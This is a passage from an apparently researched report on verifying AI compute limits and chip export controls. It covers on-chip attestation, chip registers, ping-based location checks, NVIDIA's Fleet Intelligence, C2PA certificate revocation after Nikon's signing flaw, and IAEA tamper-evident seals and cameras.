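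An on-chip method could in principle close the gap if it covered the whole chip. Attesting a single virtual machine is not enough, because another may be running on the same chip. Baker and colleagues outline software that starts with the chip, can't be turned off, and signs a certificate for every job, so that the operator could not delete a certificate or avoid creating one. They consider this an unsolved technical problem, especially when an operator disguises models and data. The software would also be vulnerable to every weakness in the chip's keys and firmware.

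With present instruments, a limit of 10²⁴ operations looks too low to verify in a large data centre without reliable on-chip records. Negotiators could choose a higher limit, but the draft sets it there because its authors consider larger runs dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

### Chips that nobody declared

Perfect records from every declared chip would still leave out chips that the verifier doesn't know about. Those chips may be in an extra row of racks in a known data centre or in a building that nobody has reported. Records from the declared chips can't reveal them unless the two groups of chips exchange data.

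Baker and colleagues propose following chips from the factory until their destruction and checking the location and owner of a random sample. Suppose an operator has moved 1% of the chips on a register to an undeclared site, and the verifier asks to see 300 chips picked at random. The probability that at least one of them is missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The verifier could inspect the chips in person or perhaps estimate their location from the timing of their replies. The number of chips to check depends on the missing share rather than on the size of the register, which is favourable for the verifier. But the register must list every chip for this to work, and chips sold before it existed or made in a factory outside the agreement have no entry to sample.

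Chips that do not work without a licence would make an undeclared site useless even if nobody found it. Again, this works only for chips that have the lock. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, and calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Regulators would more likely wait for the old chips to become obsolete and rely on sales records and intelligence services in the meantime.

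An operator could also split hidden work between a declared data centre and an undeclared one, so that neither part is large enough to attract attention. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, for example by searching each place for violations half as large as the one the treaty forbids. This would require even more precision. In the data centre with 10,000 chips, the share that the verifier could leave unexplained over a year would fall from 0.32% to 0.16%.

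How widely a verifier has to search depends on whether developers can train large models across many small sites. Baker and colleagues look for collections of thousands of chips under one owner, even if the chips are spread over several places. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which spreading out a training run barely reduces efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centres too. On that assumption, they judge that rules on data-centre computations can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Their plan relies on special-purpose verification hardware installed in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked, so it would not require a trustworthy key in every AI chip.

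## Checking where a chip is by timing its replies

An inspector can visit a data centre to see whether a registered chip is still there, but a server hundreds of kilometres away can also gather evidence. The server sends the chip a message to sign and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server.

Most of the interest in this method comes from American export controls. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the controls,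 has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress explains in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

### The challenge and the distance formula

In ping-based location verification, the verifier uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a nonce (a fresh random number), as in an attestation, and records the time. The chip signs the nonce and returns the signature. The server records when the reply arrives and checks the signature. The chip's holder cannot prepare the reply in advance or have another device answer, as long as only this chip has the key.

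In the measured time, the signal has travelled to the chip and back. This gives a maximum distance:

D ≤ s × t / 2

Here D is the distance from the server to the chip, s is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. It could be much closer, because a slow connection also delays the reply.

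The server reads both times from its own clock, so the chip's clock does not matter. Any time the chip spends signing counts as travel time, and each millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance. Network congestion also increases this distance, but because it can only slow a reply, the verifier can repeat the challenge many times and keep the shortest result.

Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, or about 300 km per millisecond. A verifier who wants a limit that no holder can beat has to use this higher speed, so a 10-millisecond reply puts the chip within 1,500 km instead of the 1,000 km for fibre.

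Researchers developed most of these timing methods to check whether cloud companies were storing customers' data in the promised country. The proposal to use them on AI chips comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The report concluded that chips would probably need only new software, and that the system would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, each priced at tens of thousands of dollars, that is less than $10 per chip.

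### Several servers and added delay

Timing replies to one server places the chip within a circle, and a second server narrows the area to where two circles overlap. Suppose the first server gets its reply in 10 milliseconds and the second, 1,500 km away, gets one in 8. At fibre speed, those times put the chip within 1,000 km of the first server and 800 km of the second. The circles overlap in a lens-shaped area 300 km wide and nearly 1,000 km long. A third server off to one side could narrow the area further.

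A holder who wants to mislead the verifier can easily delay the replies. If he adds 2 milliseconds to both replies, the circles grow to 1,200 and 1,000 km, and their overlap becomes 700 km wide. But the larger overlap still contains all of the old one, including the chip's true position. Added delay can make the chip look farther from a server, which leaves the verifier knowing less, but it cannot make the chip look nearer.

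This is true only of maximum distances. Many timing methods also estimate the chip's most likely position from typical delays, which the servers can measure by timing one another. These estimates can be much more precise. IAPS cites a recent method with a median error below 10 km where servers were plentiful and well placed. It also cites work from 2010 in which added delay moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. A chip with an unusually fast connection may also seem nearer than it is if the verifier has assumed ordinary internet speeds. A maximum distance is therefore better evidence when a smuggler is trying to deceive the verifier, even though it is less precise.

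The drawback of timing replies is that honest ones are often slow too, because internet traffic follows agreements between network companies rather than the shortest path. IAPS describes a route from Moscow to New York through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki that covers 11,050 km, although the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At fibre speed, 356 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply this slow would not help the verifier narrow down the chip's location.

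### Ruling out a forbidden country

Export officials may need to know only that a chip is not in China or Russia, which IAPS treats as a separate and easier problem than finding its location. A chip passes if its maximum possible distance from some server is shorter than the distance from that server to the nearest forbidden place. To pass, the round trip can take at most twice the distance from the server to that place, divided by the signal speed.

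| Server | Place to rule out | Rough distance | Longest round trip at fibre speed | At the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Mumbai | Moscow | 5,000 km | 50 ms | 33 ms |

These are distances between cities, so ruling out a whole country takes an even faster reply if its border is closer. In Gdańsk, the server and the chip would have to be very close together and have a good connection. IAPS therefore expects that a few servers each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, but that in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe one server might cover only a single large city or subregion.

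The last row fits a real case. AI Frontiers recounts a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. The buyer could have been required to prove that the chips were still in India by having them reply to a server in Mumbai. No reply from Moscow could have reached that server within 33 milliseconds by any route. A slower reply would have given investigators a reason to ask where the chips were, though it would not have proved that they were in Russia.

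IAPS recommends a hard time limit for the same reason. A chip that answers too slowly fails, whatever the cause, so its holder gains nothing by adding delay. But an honest owner's chip can also fail if its connection is poor. In IAPS's trials with real internet delays, the strict version of the test, which assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, seemed likely to fail often, perhaps for more than half of the chips that were close to a server. A looser limit would let most honest chips pass, but a dishonest holder might be able to beat it.

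### The coordinates in a signed photo

The location stored with a signed photo is much weaker evidence than a timed reply. A camera that records its location usually gets the coordinates from a satellite receiver and copies them into the file before signing. The signature protects both the coordinates and the camera's clock time from later changes, but the camera cannot check that either was correct.

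A satellite receiver also works out distances from the timing of signals. But GPS satellites broadcast to everyone and receive no reply, and their civilian signal is unencrypted, so the receiver cannot distinguish a genuine signal from an imitation. Researchers at the University of Texas used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. Another group developed a GPS attack for about $200. A photographer could fake a picture's location without breaking the camera's signature, because the camera would sign the false coordinates.

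Some receivers resist false signals, but IAPS found that few people had adopted them and that they usually need extra antennas or other parts, which an AI chip has little room for. Encrypted satellite signals are mostly reserved for armed forces. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

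Timing replies would be harder to use with cameras, because a landmark server would have to exchange messages with the camera when the photo is taken, much as the base station was meant to do in the authenticated camera of 1996. An editor who opens the photo a day later can't run the check, and a photographer in a war zone may have no connection. A chip in a data centre stays online for months, so a server can ping it at any time.

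### What the timing actually locates

A fast, correctly signed reply proves that something with the key was near the server. The verifier concludes that the chip was nearby because she believes the key has never left it. If someone has extracted the key, the distance calculation is still correct, but it applies to whatever holds the copy, and the chip could be anywhere. IAPS acknowledges this dependence and leaves the key's security largely to other research.

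*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, a paper by Tee and Happel for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes identifying a GPU without the key, by small physical differences in its hardware. A smuggler who could copy a key to another machine could not copy these differences. The prototype recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. An export register might contain hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model, and the prototype would have to tell them apart after months of wear and at different temperatures. The verifier would also need to obtain the fingerprint during the timed exchange to be sure that the recognised chip was the one that had answered.

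The landmark servers need protection too. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift the estimated position by about 700 km. A server close to a forbidden country gives the most useful measurements but is also the easiest for that country's agents to reach.

Some chips will not reply at all. A smuggled chip may fail to reply because its new owner has blocked the connection, but a chip in a shipping container or a warehouse will not reply either. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing reveals little about chips before someone installs them. Even with a register of chips, the verifier needs to know how long a new chip may reasonably take to come online before treating a missing reply as suspicious.

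### CSET's comparison of methods

The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It judges each way of locating a chip on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It compares physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

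Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the others fell short on security and that some also lacked verifiability or accuracy. Video inspections, for example, cost less than a visit, but IAPS warns that a chip's holder could stage them or supply an AI-generated video. An inspector watching from another country would then struggle to tell whether the video shows something real, as an editor would with a signed photo of a screen.

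The CSET researchers compared the two remaining methods by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and calculating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This result depends on assumptions about how often pings would expose a smuggler trying to evade them. Feldgoise also said that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost and trouble would deter.

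CSET is more reserved about location verification than IAPS was two years earlier. It calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and says the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relying on a report in Tech Times, describes two that CSET identified. Pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. They also do not show who is using a chip, so a company in China could rent time on one in a permitted location. According to the same article, an opponent with enough money and expertise could also fake a permitted location.

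At the limit of 20 miles (32 km), a signal in fibre makes the round trip in about a third of a millisecond. To locate a chip more precisely, the verifier would have to account for every delay in the network and the chip to within less than that.

CSET recommends checking chips routinely with pings and following up leads with physical inspections. The pings help by narrowing down which chips to inspect. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1,000 of the 100,000 chips on a register. An inspector who picks chips at random has a 1% chance of finding a diverted one each time. If all the diverted chips fail the timing test and 5% of the honest ones do too, she can pick from a list of 5,950 suspects, and her chance rises to about 17%. But if half of the honest chips fail, as IAPS feared for the strictest version of the test, the list grows to 50,500 and her chance is only about 2%. How useful the pings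 are therefore depends heavily on how well the verifier places the servers and sets the time limits.

CSET would at first let companies choose any method that meets the four criteria, so that they can test it in practice. BIS would decide later whether to prescribe one. CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. But CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest like the one a chip designer would have in checking up on its own customers.

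### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already runs a service, Fleet Intelligence, that could do part of this work. NVIDIA presented it in December 2025 as an optional tool for companies that want to keep their GPUs running efficiently. Customers install a small open-source program, the agent, on their own servers. The agent sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud service, where customers can view all their GPUs on a dashboard.

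The agent collects data on the server, the GPUs, the links between them and the network, including power use, temperature, memory bandwidth and hardware errors, according to NVIDIA's May 2026 announcement of the finished product. It can read these data but cannot change how the server works. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, NVIDIA could not use the agent to switch off a chip that turned up in China, but could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there.

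The service also checks each GPU's attestation once a day, or whenever the customer asks. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, but not where it is.

NVIDIA has said less about how it determines the location. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) cites a company official who said that the software would use the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers and would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. The May announcement does not mention timing, but describes a display that groups servers by the physical or cloud location in which the customer enrolled them. An auditor who saw only that label would be relying on the customer's word, much as a reader relies on the coordinates in a photo. Signed and timed replies would be considerably better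 evidence, provided NVIDIA uses the maximum distance the delay allows and does not just estimate a likely position.

The service works with three generations of NVIDIA's data-centre chips: Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It offers attestation only for the last two, so an owner of H100s, which are Hopper chips, can monitor them but cannot use the service to prove that they are genuine. This is a considerable gap for export controls, because Hopper chips were already on the market when the smuggling began.

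NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the number was growing. Voltgrid News notes that the company gave no total for comparison. NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to an estimate in the RAND working paper on verifying AI agreements, so the service covers the equivalent of about 2.5% of that year's shipments. It also covers less than a quarter as many GPUs as smugglers are thought to have taken into China in two years.

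*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and that installing it has been optional until now. A smuggler would decline to install it. The November announcement makes the tool compulsory for one group of customers, cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs, and presents it as a way for them to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Together, these measures are close to the combination that CSET recommends, except that NVIDIA operates the service instead of an independent third party.

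## Withdrawing trust from devices already sold

NVIDIA's daily check of a GPU's attestation is useful only while the certificate behind it can be trusted. After someone breaks the security of a camera or a chip, the maker has to withdraw trust from devices that customers already own. It stops issuing certificates and revokes the existing ones. Verifiers then have to check whether a certificate has been revoked, and the devices need repaired firmware and new certificates.

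The maker can't start any of this until it learns of the break. Nikon found out because a photographer described the flaw on a public forum. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, keeps a list of verified news publishers and accepts only certificate authorities that require key owners to report any mishandling of their keys. Such a report must lead to revocation. This works for a newspaper, which is harmed if somebody else signs in its name, but an operator who has extracted the key from his own chip won't report it. A regulator would have to learn of the break from researchers, an informant or evidence that contradicts the operator's reports.

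### Nikon's suspension and the cameras that stayed offline

Eight days after releasing the firmware, Nikon confirmed a flaw that let the Z6III sign pictures it had not taken. In its notice, which appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), Nikon promised an update once it had completed its corrective measures.

The suspension kept new users out but did not disable cameras that already had certificates. According to PetaPixel, a Z6III immediately loses its certificates and its ability to sign when it connects to Nikon's cloud service, but a camera that stays offline can still sign. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes the same gap. The deletion mostly affected people who posed no threat, because honest photographers routinely connect their cameras, while forgers have good reason to stay offline.

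Later in September, Nikon emailed its users that it was invalidating every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. It also told them that pictures already signed could no longer serve as proof of where they came from. heise online's *Photo news* says that Nikon also switched off its own online verification for all its cameras, although the Z6III was the first Nikon product to support the service. In October 2025, Nikon's Canadian website still presented the service without mentioning the suspension.

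The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year later, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon announced that day that its cloud service would gain picture storage in October, but gave no date for the return of signing. The flaw does not explain the delay. Nobody had extracted a key, so new certificates and firmware that closed the faulty path should have been enough. Horshack, who discovered the flaw, thought Nikon had done everything it could by revoking the certificates and hoped it would release such an update.

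### Checking tools that do not ask

A verifier has two ways to check whether a certificate has been revoked. The certificate authority may publish a list of all revoked certificates, which the verifier downloads and searches. Or the verifier may use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to ask the authority's server about one certificate and get a signed answer.

C2PA's specification supports using OCSP to check whether a certificate has been revoked, but it makes the online query optional because the query could reveal to an observer which picture someone is checking. If the verifier's software skips the query or the server doesn't respond, the software records this for information and does not reject the picture. A revoked certificate therefore causes a failure only if the software receives a response from the server or the file already contains one.

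PetaPixel found that the available tools did not check by default whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack forced them to check, his falsely signed pictures failed, as they should. He filed a request to make the check standard in c2patool, a widely used open-source program. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Changelog* for the program lists no such change up to June 2026. In late November 2026 the Initiative's *Settings reference*, which documents the underlying software library, still gave "false" as the default for fetching a certificate's status. The C2PA standard does provide for a general recall of certificates, although heise online's columnist supposed that C2PA had no plans for one. Most of the benefit of a recall is lost if the tools don't check for it.

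Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested Horshack's AI-generated picture in two tools that conform to the standard. Adobe's Inspect reported that the signature was valid and Verifieddit reported that it was invalid, but neither showed the revocation. The paper says the revocation happened in November 2025 and the test more than six months later. Both can't be right, because the paper was published in April 2026. PetaPixel's date of September for the revocation fits better.

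They want C2PA to require the check, and they argue that downloadable lists, which the standard forbids, would protect privacy better than OCSP because someone who downloads the whole list does not reveal which picture she is checking. Such lists would suit cameras that keep one certificate for a long time. They would work less well for Google's Pixel phones, which use a new key for every picture, because revoking a single phone could add thousands of entries.

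### Which older signatures survive

Revocation also raises the question of what to do with pictures that the device signed earlier. The device's own clock can't settle it, because anyone with a stolen key can write any date into a file. A trusted timestamp can. The signing software sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the result and returns it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* compares this authority to a notary. Under C2PA's rules, a signature can survive a later revocation if

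time on the timestamp < time of revocation

A photographer without a connection can add the timestamp later, but it then proves only that the signature existed by that later time.

This rule works well if a thief steals a key on a known date, but Nikon's flaw was present from the day the firmware came out. Suppose one Z6III owner signed and timestamped a genuine picture on 30 August, and a forger did the same with a false one. Both pictures remain valid if Nikon dates the revocation to 4 September, when it confirmed the flaw, and both fail if it uses the release date, 27 August. Nikon in effect chose the earlier date when it told customers that none of their signed pictures could serve as proof. It could not re-sign the honest owner's picture, because the signature did not distinguish it from the forgery.

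A file can also carry a signed record of the certificate's status, so that later verifiers do not need a connection. The Content Authenticity Initiative presents this as an advantage of timestamps. But a record fetched on 30 August would have correctly shown that Nikon had not revoked the certificate, and could not have reflected what Nikon learned five days later. The open-source library has a setting to check the live status first, but it too is off by default.

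Timestamps also have weaknesses. Golaszewski and colleagues showed that someone can replace a picture's timestamp and that checking tools then display the new date without a warning. An honest timestamp authority certifies only the current time, so a replacement timestamp from it can make a picture look newer but not older. Expiry is another problem. C2PA says that verifiers can check timestamped signatures indefinitely, but a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

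### What the conformance programme has changed

The coalition launched its conformance programme quietly in June 2025 and then opened it to submissions, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The programme was still very new when Nikon's flaw appeared. C2PA's public Verify website already relied on an interim list of known signers. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026 and is replacing it with two official lists, one of the authorities that certify signing products and one of time-stamping authorities. The Verify website was still using the interim list in February 2026.

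A frozen list is an odd basis for security, because C2PA promised not to add to it or update it, which taken literally means that it would not remove a bad entry either. Content signed while an interim certificate was valid will also count as valid indefinitely under the older rules. C2PA accepted this to avoid disrupting companies that had adopted the standard early.

The programme's assurance levels give verifiers an option between full trust and rejection. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) advises developers of checking tools to explore how to display low-security signatures so that people don't rely on them too much.

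C2PA says the programme ensures that products create and check signed records correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that it sets no security requirements for checking tools and relies largely on what companies report about themselves, without examining how their products work. Their criticism is supported by the Nikon picture, on which two conforming tools gave opposite results. Golaszewski and colleagues say version 2.3 of the specification adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. heise online's columnist proposes that the member companies test each other's new firmware before release, even if this causes delays.

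### Demanding current firmware from a chip

Attestation makes recovery easier for AI chips than for cameras. The verifier's nonce shows that a report is new, so no timestamp is needed. The report also identifies the chip's firmware, so the regulator can reject every version older than the repaired one. An operator who stays offline to avoid the update, as a Z6III owner could, will soon be unable to produce an acceptable report.

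A regulator can also require verifiers to check for revocation. C2PA cannot make everyone who views a photo do this, but a regulator could do all the checking itself or assign it to a few approved auditors. The privacy objection largely disappears because the regulator already has a register of the chips and their owners. The regulator could also treat an unanswered revocation query as a failed check.

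A regulator that withdraws trust from a chip must still decide whether to believe the chip's old reports. Suppose it has added up a year of signed computation totals and then learns that operators could have forged them all along. Its records show when each report arrived, but not whether the signing key was still secret at that time. To check the totals, it would have to compare them with power readings, traffic records or the developer's logs, which is possible only if somebody has kept them.

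The maker can issue new certificates only if something inside the chip is still secret. If a firmware flaw exposed only the attestation key, repaired firmware could generate another and use the secret fused into the silicon to authenticate it. If the fused secret has leaked, anyone with a copy can also request a new certificate, and the maker can't tell remotely which request comes from the chip.

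Firmware updates cannot fix some flaws, including the weakness behind the 2025 attacks on server processors. Intel and AMD have an understandable reason not to revoke the certificates of every affected processor, because that would take attestation away from cloud customers who trust the company running the data center. A regulator that does not trust that company needs a stricter policy, and could keep its own list of processor models whose reports it no longer accepts, much as IPTC keeps a list for news publishers alongside C2PA's.

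### A revoked chip still computes

After its certificate is revoked, a device still works but can no longer prove what it could before. Revoking a Z6III's certificate mostly protects an editor who checks properly, because she won't accept the camera's signatures. But a chip without a certificate can still train a model, so revocation doesn't stop the hidden training that the regulator is trying to prevent.

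Take a data centre with 10,000 chips, of which 3,000 belong to a model with a newly discovered flaw. The regulator revokes their certificates. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in

10²⁴ / (3,000 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 333,000 seconds

or just under four days. Few makers could develop, test and install a repair in that time. The regulator would therefore need other evidence ready before the break, such as power meters outside the chips or inspectors who can arrive within a day or two. Otherwise it would have to order the operator to switch off the 3,000 chips and find a way to confirm that he had.

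If exploiting a flaw requires physical access, the regulator may do better to downgrade the reports than to reject them, using something like C2PA's assurance levels. It would still collect the reports but inspect the affected servers more often. This would keep honest operators in business and preserve whatever evidence the reports still provide, though the regulator could no longer rely on them alone.

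### Cutting off a licensed chip

If the chips need renewed licences, staying offline does not help the holder. Unlike a Z6III, which keeps signing without any contact from Nikon, a licensed chip eventually halts if it receives no renewal from the regulator. This works only if the security breach has left the licensing lock intact.

The length of the licence determines how much computing the holder can still do. Petrie's sample licence lasts just under a week, in which the 3,000 chips could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well above the draft treaty's limit. To keep the chips below that limit, the regulator would have to issue licences lasting less than four days.

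Camera makers could apply the same principle by issuing certificates that expire after a few days. A forger who kept a camera offline would soon be unable to produce acceptable signatures, but so would a photographer who spent two weeks in a disaster area without a connection.

Suppose a regulator has good evidence that operators have extracted keys from 1,000 of 100,000 chips but cannot tell which ones. Revoking all the certificates would force the owners of the other 99,000 chips to prove their honesty in some other way, while refusing all the licences would leave those chips idle.

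A wrongly revoked certificate can also be easier to put right than a wrongly withheld licence. C2PA's specification allows a certificate authority to put a certificate on hold while it investigates. If the authority lifts the hold, verifiers treat the certificate as good, and pictures signed during the hold can pass. An operator whose chips stood idle for three weeks cannot recover that time. A regulator would be sensible to suspend trust in the chips' reports immediately, but withhold licences only from chips with specific evidence against them or from owners who miss the repair deadline. The risk is that a dishonest operator uses the time before the deadline, which may be all he needs if the limit is low.

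### Useful lives and replacement costs

The Z6III cost $2,697 in September 2025, according to Nikon Rumors. Baker and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000. Replacing 10,000 cameras would cost about $27 million, and replacing 10,000 chips would cost about $300 million. But most camera owners would keep using theirs without signatures.

Idle chips lose value quickly. Petrie and colleagues estimate that older chips stop mattering for frontier development after 2.7 to 3.9 years. A one-year suspension, about as long as Nikon's had lasted by August, would therefore use up 26% to 37% of the chips' most valuable period. For 10,000 chips bought at $30,000 each, that share of the purchase price is $77 million to $111 million, not counting the idle data centre or the delayed models. An operator facing these losses would press the regulator hard to restore the licences before the repair was ready.

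The short life of AI chips helps with flaws that nobody can repair, because a flawed generation leaves the frontier within about four years. Cameras can stay in use much longer. When ElcomSoft published its forged pictures in 2010, the affected models included the EOS 20D, which Canon had introduced in 2004. But older chips may still matter under a treaty with a fixed limit. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 1,000 old H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days.

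Replacement also requires a product without the flaw, and TEE.fail affects even Intel's Xeon 6. Once a manufacturer sells central processors that resist the attack, an operator could replace only those and keep the more expensive GPUs.

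## Sealed cameras in nuclear plants and the role of inspectors

Until someone sells a processor that resists these attacks, an operator can defeat a chip's attestation inside his own building, possibly without leaving a trace. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has a similar problem with its surveillance cameras. They are the closest camera precedent for on-chip mechanisms because the party being watched controls the building. The agency accepts that a plant's operator could open a camera, and focuses on ensuring that its inspectors would notice.

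### The camera, its core and its keys

*Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes the agency's Next Generation Surveillance System. Each camera sits in a tamper-indicating container and can run on batteries for long periods. A secure core surrounds the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the cryptographic secrets, and actively detects attempts to open it. Three layers of cryptography protect the pictures' authenticity and confidentiality. Because the core encloses both the sensor and the keys, an operator can't easily insert another picture between them, though he could still put a photograph in front of the lens.

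The camera takes still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. Stills save battery power and are easier to review than film. Enrichment plants need short intervals, but storage halls can use longer ones, because moving material there takes a crane and the work would still appear in the pictures. Software detects movement in the pictures, and inspectors compare it with the operator's declarations.

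A seal over a camera's lid does not reveal a hole drilled through its side. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes how the housing of one model, the DCM-C5, reveals such damage. Optical fibres run through the walls, so a cut interrupts the light in them. The walls are anodised aluminium, whose oxide layer looks different from the metal below, so a cut also leaves a visible mark. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency has almost completed its transition to cameras based on the DCM-C5 and a companion model.

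Sandia National Laboratories has developed related monitoring devices, including a camera and an electronic seal. In *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, Coram, Hymel and colleagues explicitly treat the plant's operator as the adversary. In their later designs, each device generates its own signing key, and the inspectorate certifies the matching public key before installation, for example at its headquarters. The certificate chain therefore ends with the inspectorate, whereas Canon's and NVIDIA's end with the manufacturer. If a device detects an attempt to get inside, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key, so the inspectorate can see from its messages that someone may have tampered with it.

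### Seals and the people who check them

The agency puts seals on containers of nuclear material, on important plant equipment and on its own instruments. Fournier describes four types.

| Seal | How it shows tampering | How inspectors check it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cap | Unique markings on the inner surfaces, recorded beforehand | Replace it and take it back to headquarters |
| COBRA | Closing it cuts some strands of a fibre-optic cable at random, which creates a unique pattern of light | Photograph the pattern on site and compare it with the original |
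| Electronic | Light pulses through a fibre loop, and a memory records each opening and closing | Read the record, remotely if necessary |
| Laser mapping | A detailed map of the weld that closes a container | Scan the weld again and compare the maps |

Newer versions are replacing some of these. One is a passive seal that inspectors can check on site, which saves many trips back to headquarters.

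In 2023 the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras, verified 26,000 seals and received data remotely from 165 facilities. Its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field. The following year the IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verification activities at over 1,380 facilities and other locations, an average of between two and three per location.

### Why evidence can be enough

A tamper-evident device shows that someone has opened it, while a tamper-resistant device is hard to open or disables itself when someone tries. The IAEA's cameras have some resistance, but their security depends on inspectors finding out if a plant operator opens a camera, changes something and closes it again. It does not depend on keeping the operator out forever, since he controls the building, has tools and plenty of time, and could smash the camera.

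An opened seal gives inspectors a reason to ask questions and visit. If the case remains unresolved, the agency can take it to its Board of Governors, where it becomes a diplomatic matter. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, refusing to cooperate can itself count as a sign of a violation.

If cheating would gain an operator G, and getting caught would cost him L, he has reason to hold back as long as

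p × L > G

where p is the probability that the inspectors notice. If L is 20 times G, a detection probability just above 5% is enough. The inspectors can therefore manage with imperfect seals, provided somebody is willing and able to impose the cost.

Iran's case shows how much depends on that condition. In June 2021, sabotage damaged the agency's cameras at Karaj, a workshop for centrifuge parts. Iran investigated whether the attackers had used the cameras, and the agency "categorically" denied that they had, according to NDTV. At a press conference on the replacement cameras, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that they would be sealed and that any opening would be registered (DT Next's *IAEA showcases new surveillance cameras to be placed at Iran's nuclear site* (2021)). Iran let the agency install them that December, but the agency could not be sure that the workshop had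 produced nothing in the meantime.

In June 2022 Iran withdrew its consent to cameras that went beyond its basic obligations. The Egyptian Gazette reported Grossi's statement that Iran was removing 27 of them. IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022) explains that the agency's own inspectors took down the cameras at three sites and stored them there, with their data, under seal. This surveillance ended without anyone having to defeat a seal or extract a key. The agency knew at once that it had lost the surveillance, but knowing this did not restore it. It estimated that it could tolerate an interruption of three to four weeks before needing much stricter measures to check Iran's declarations.

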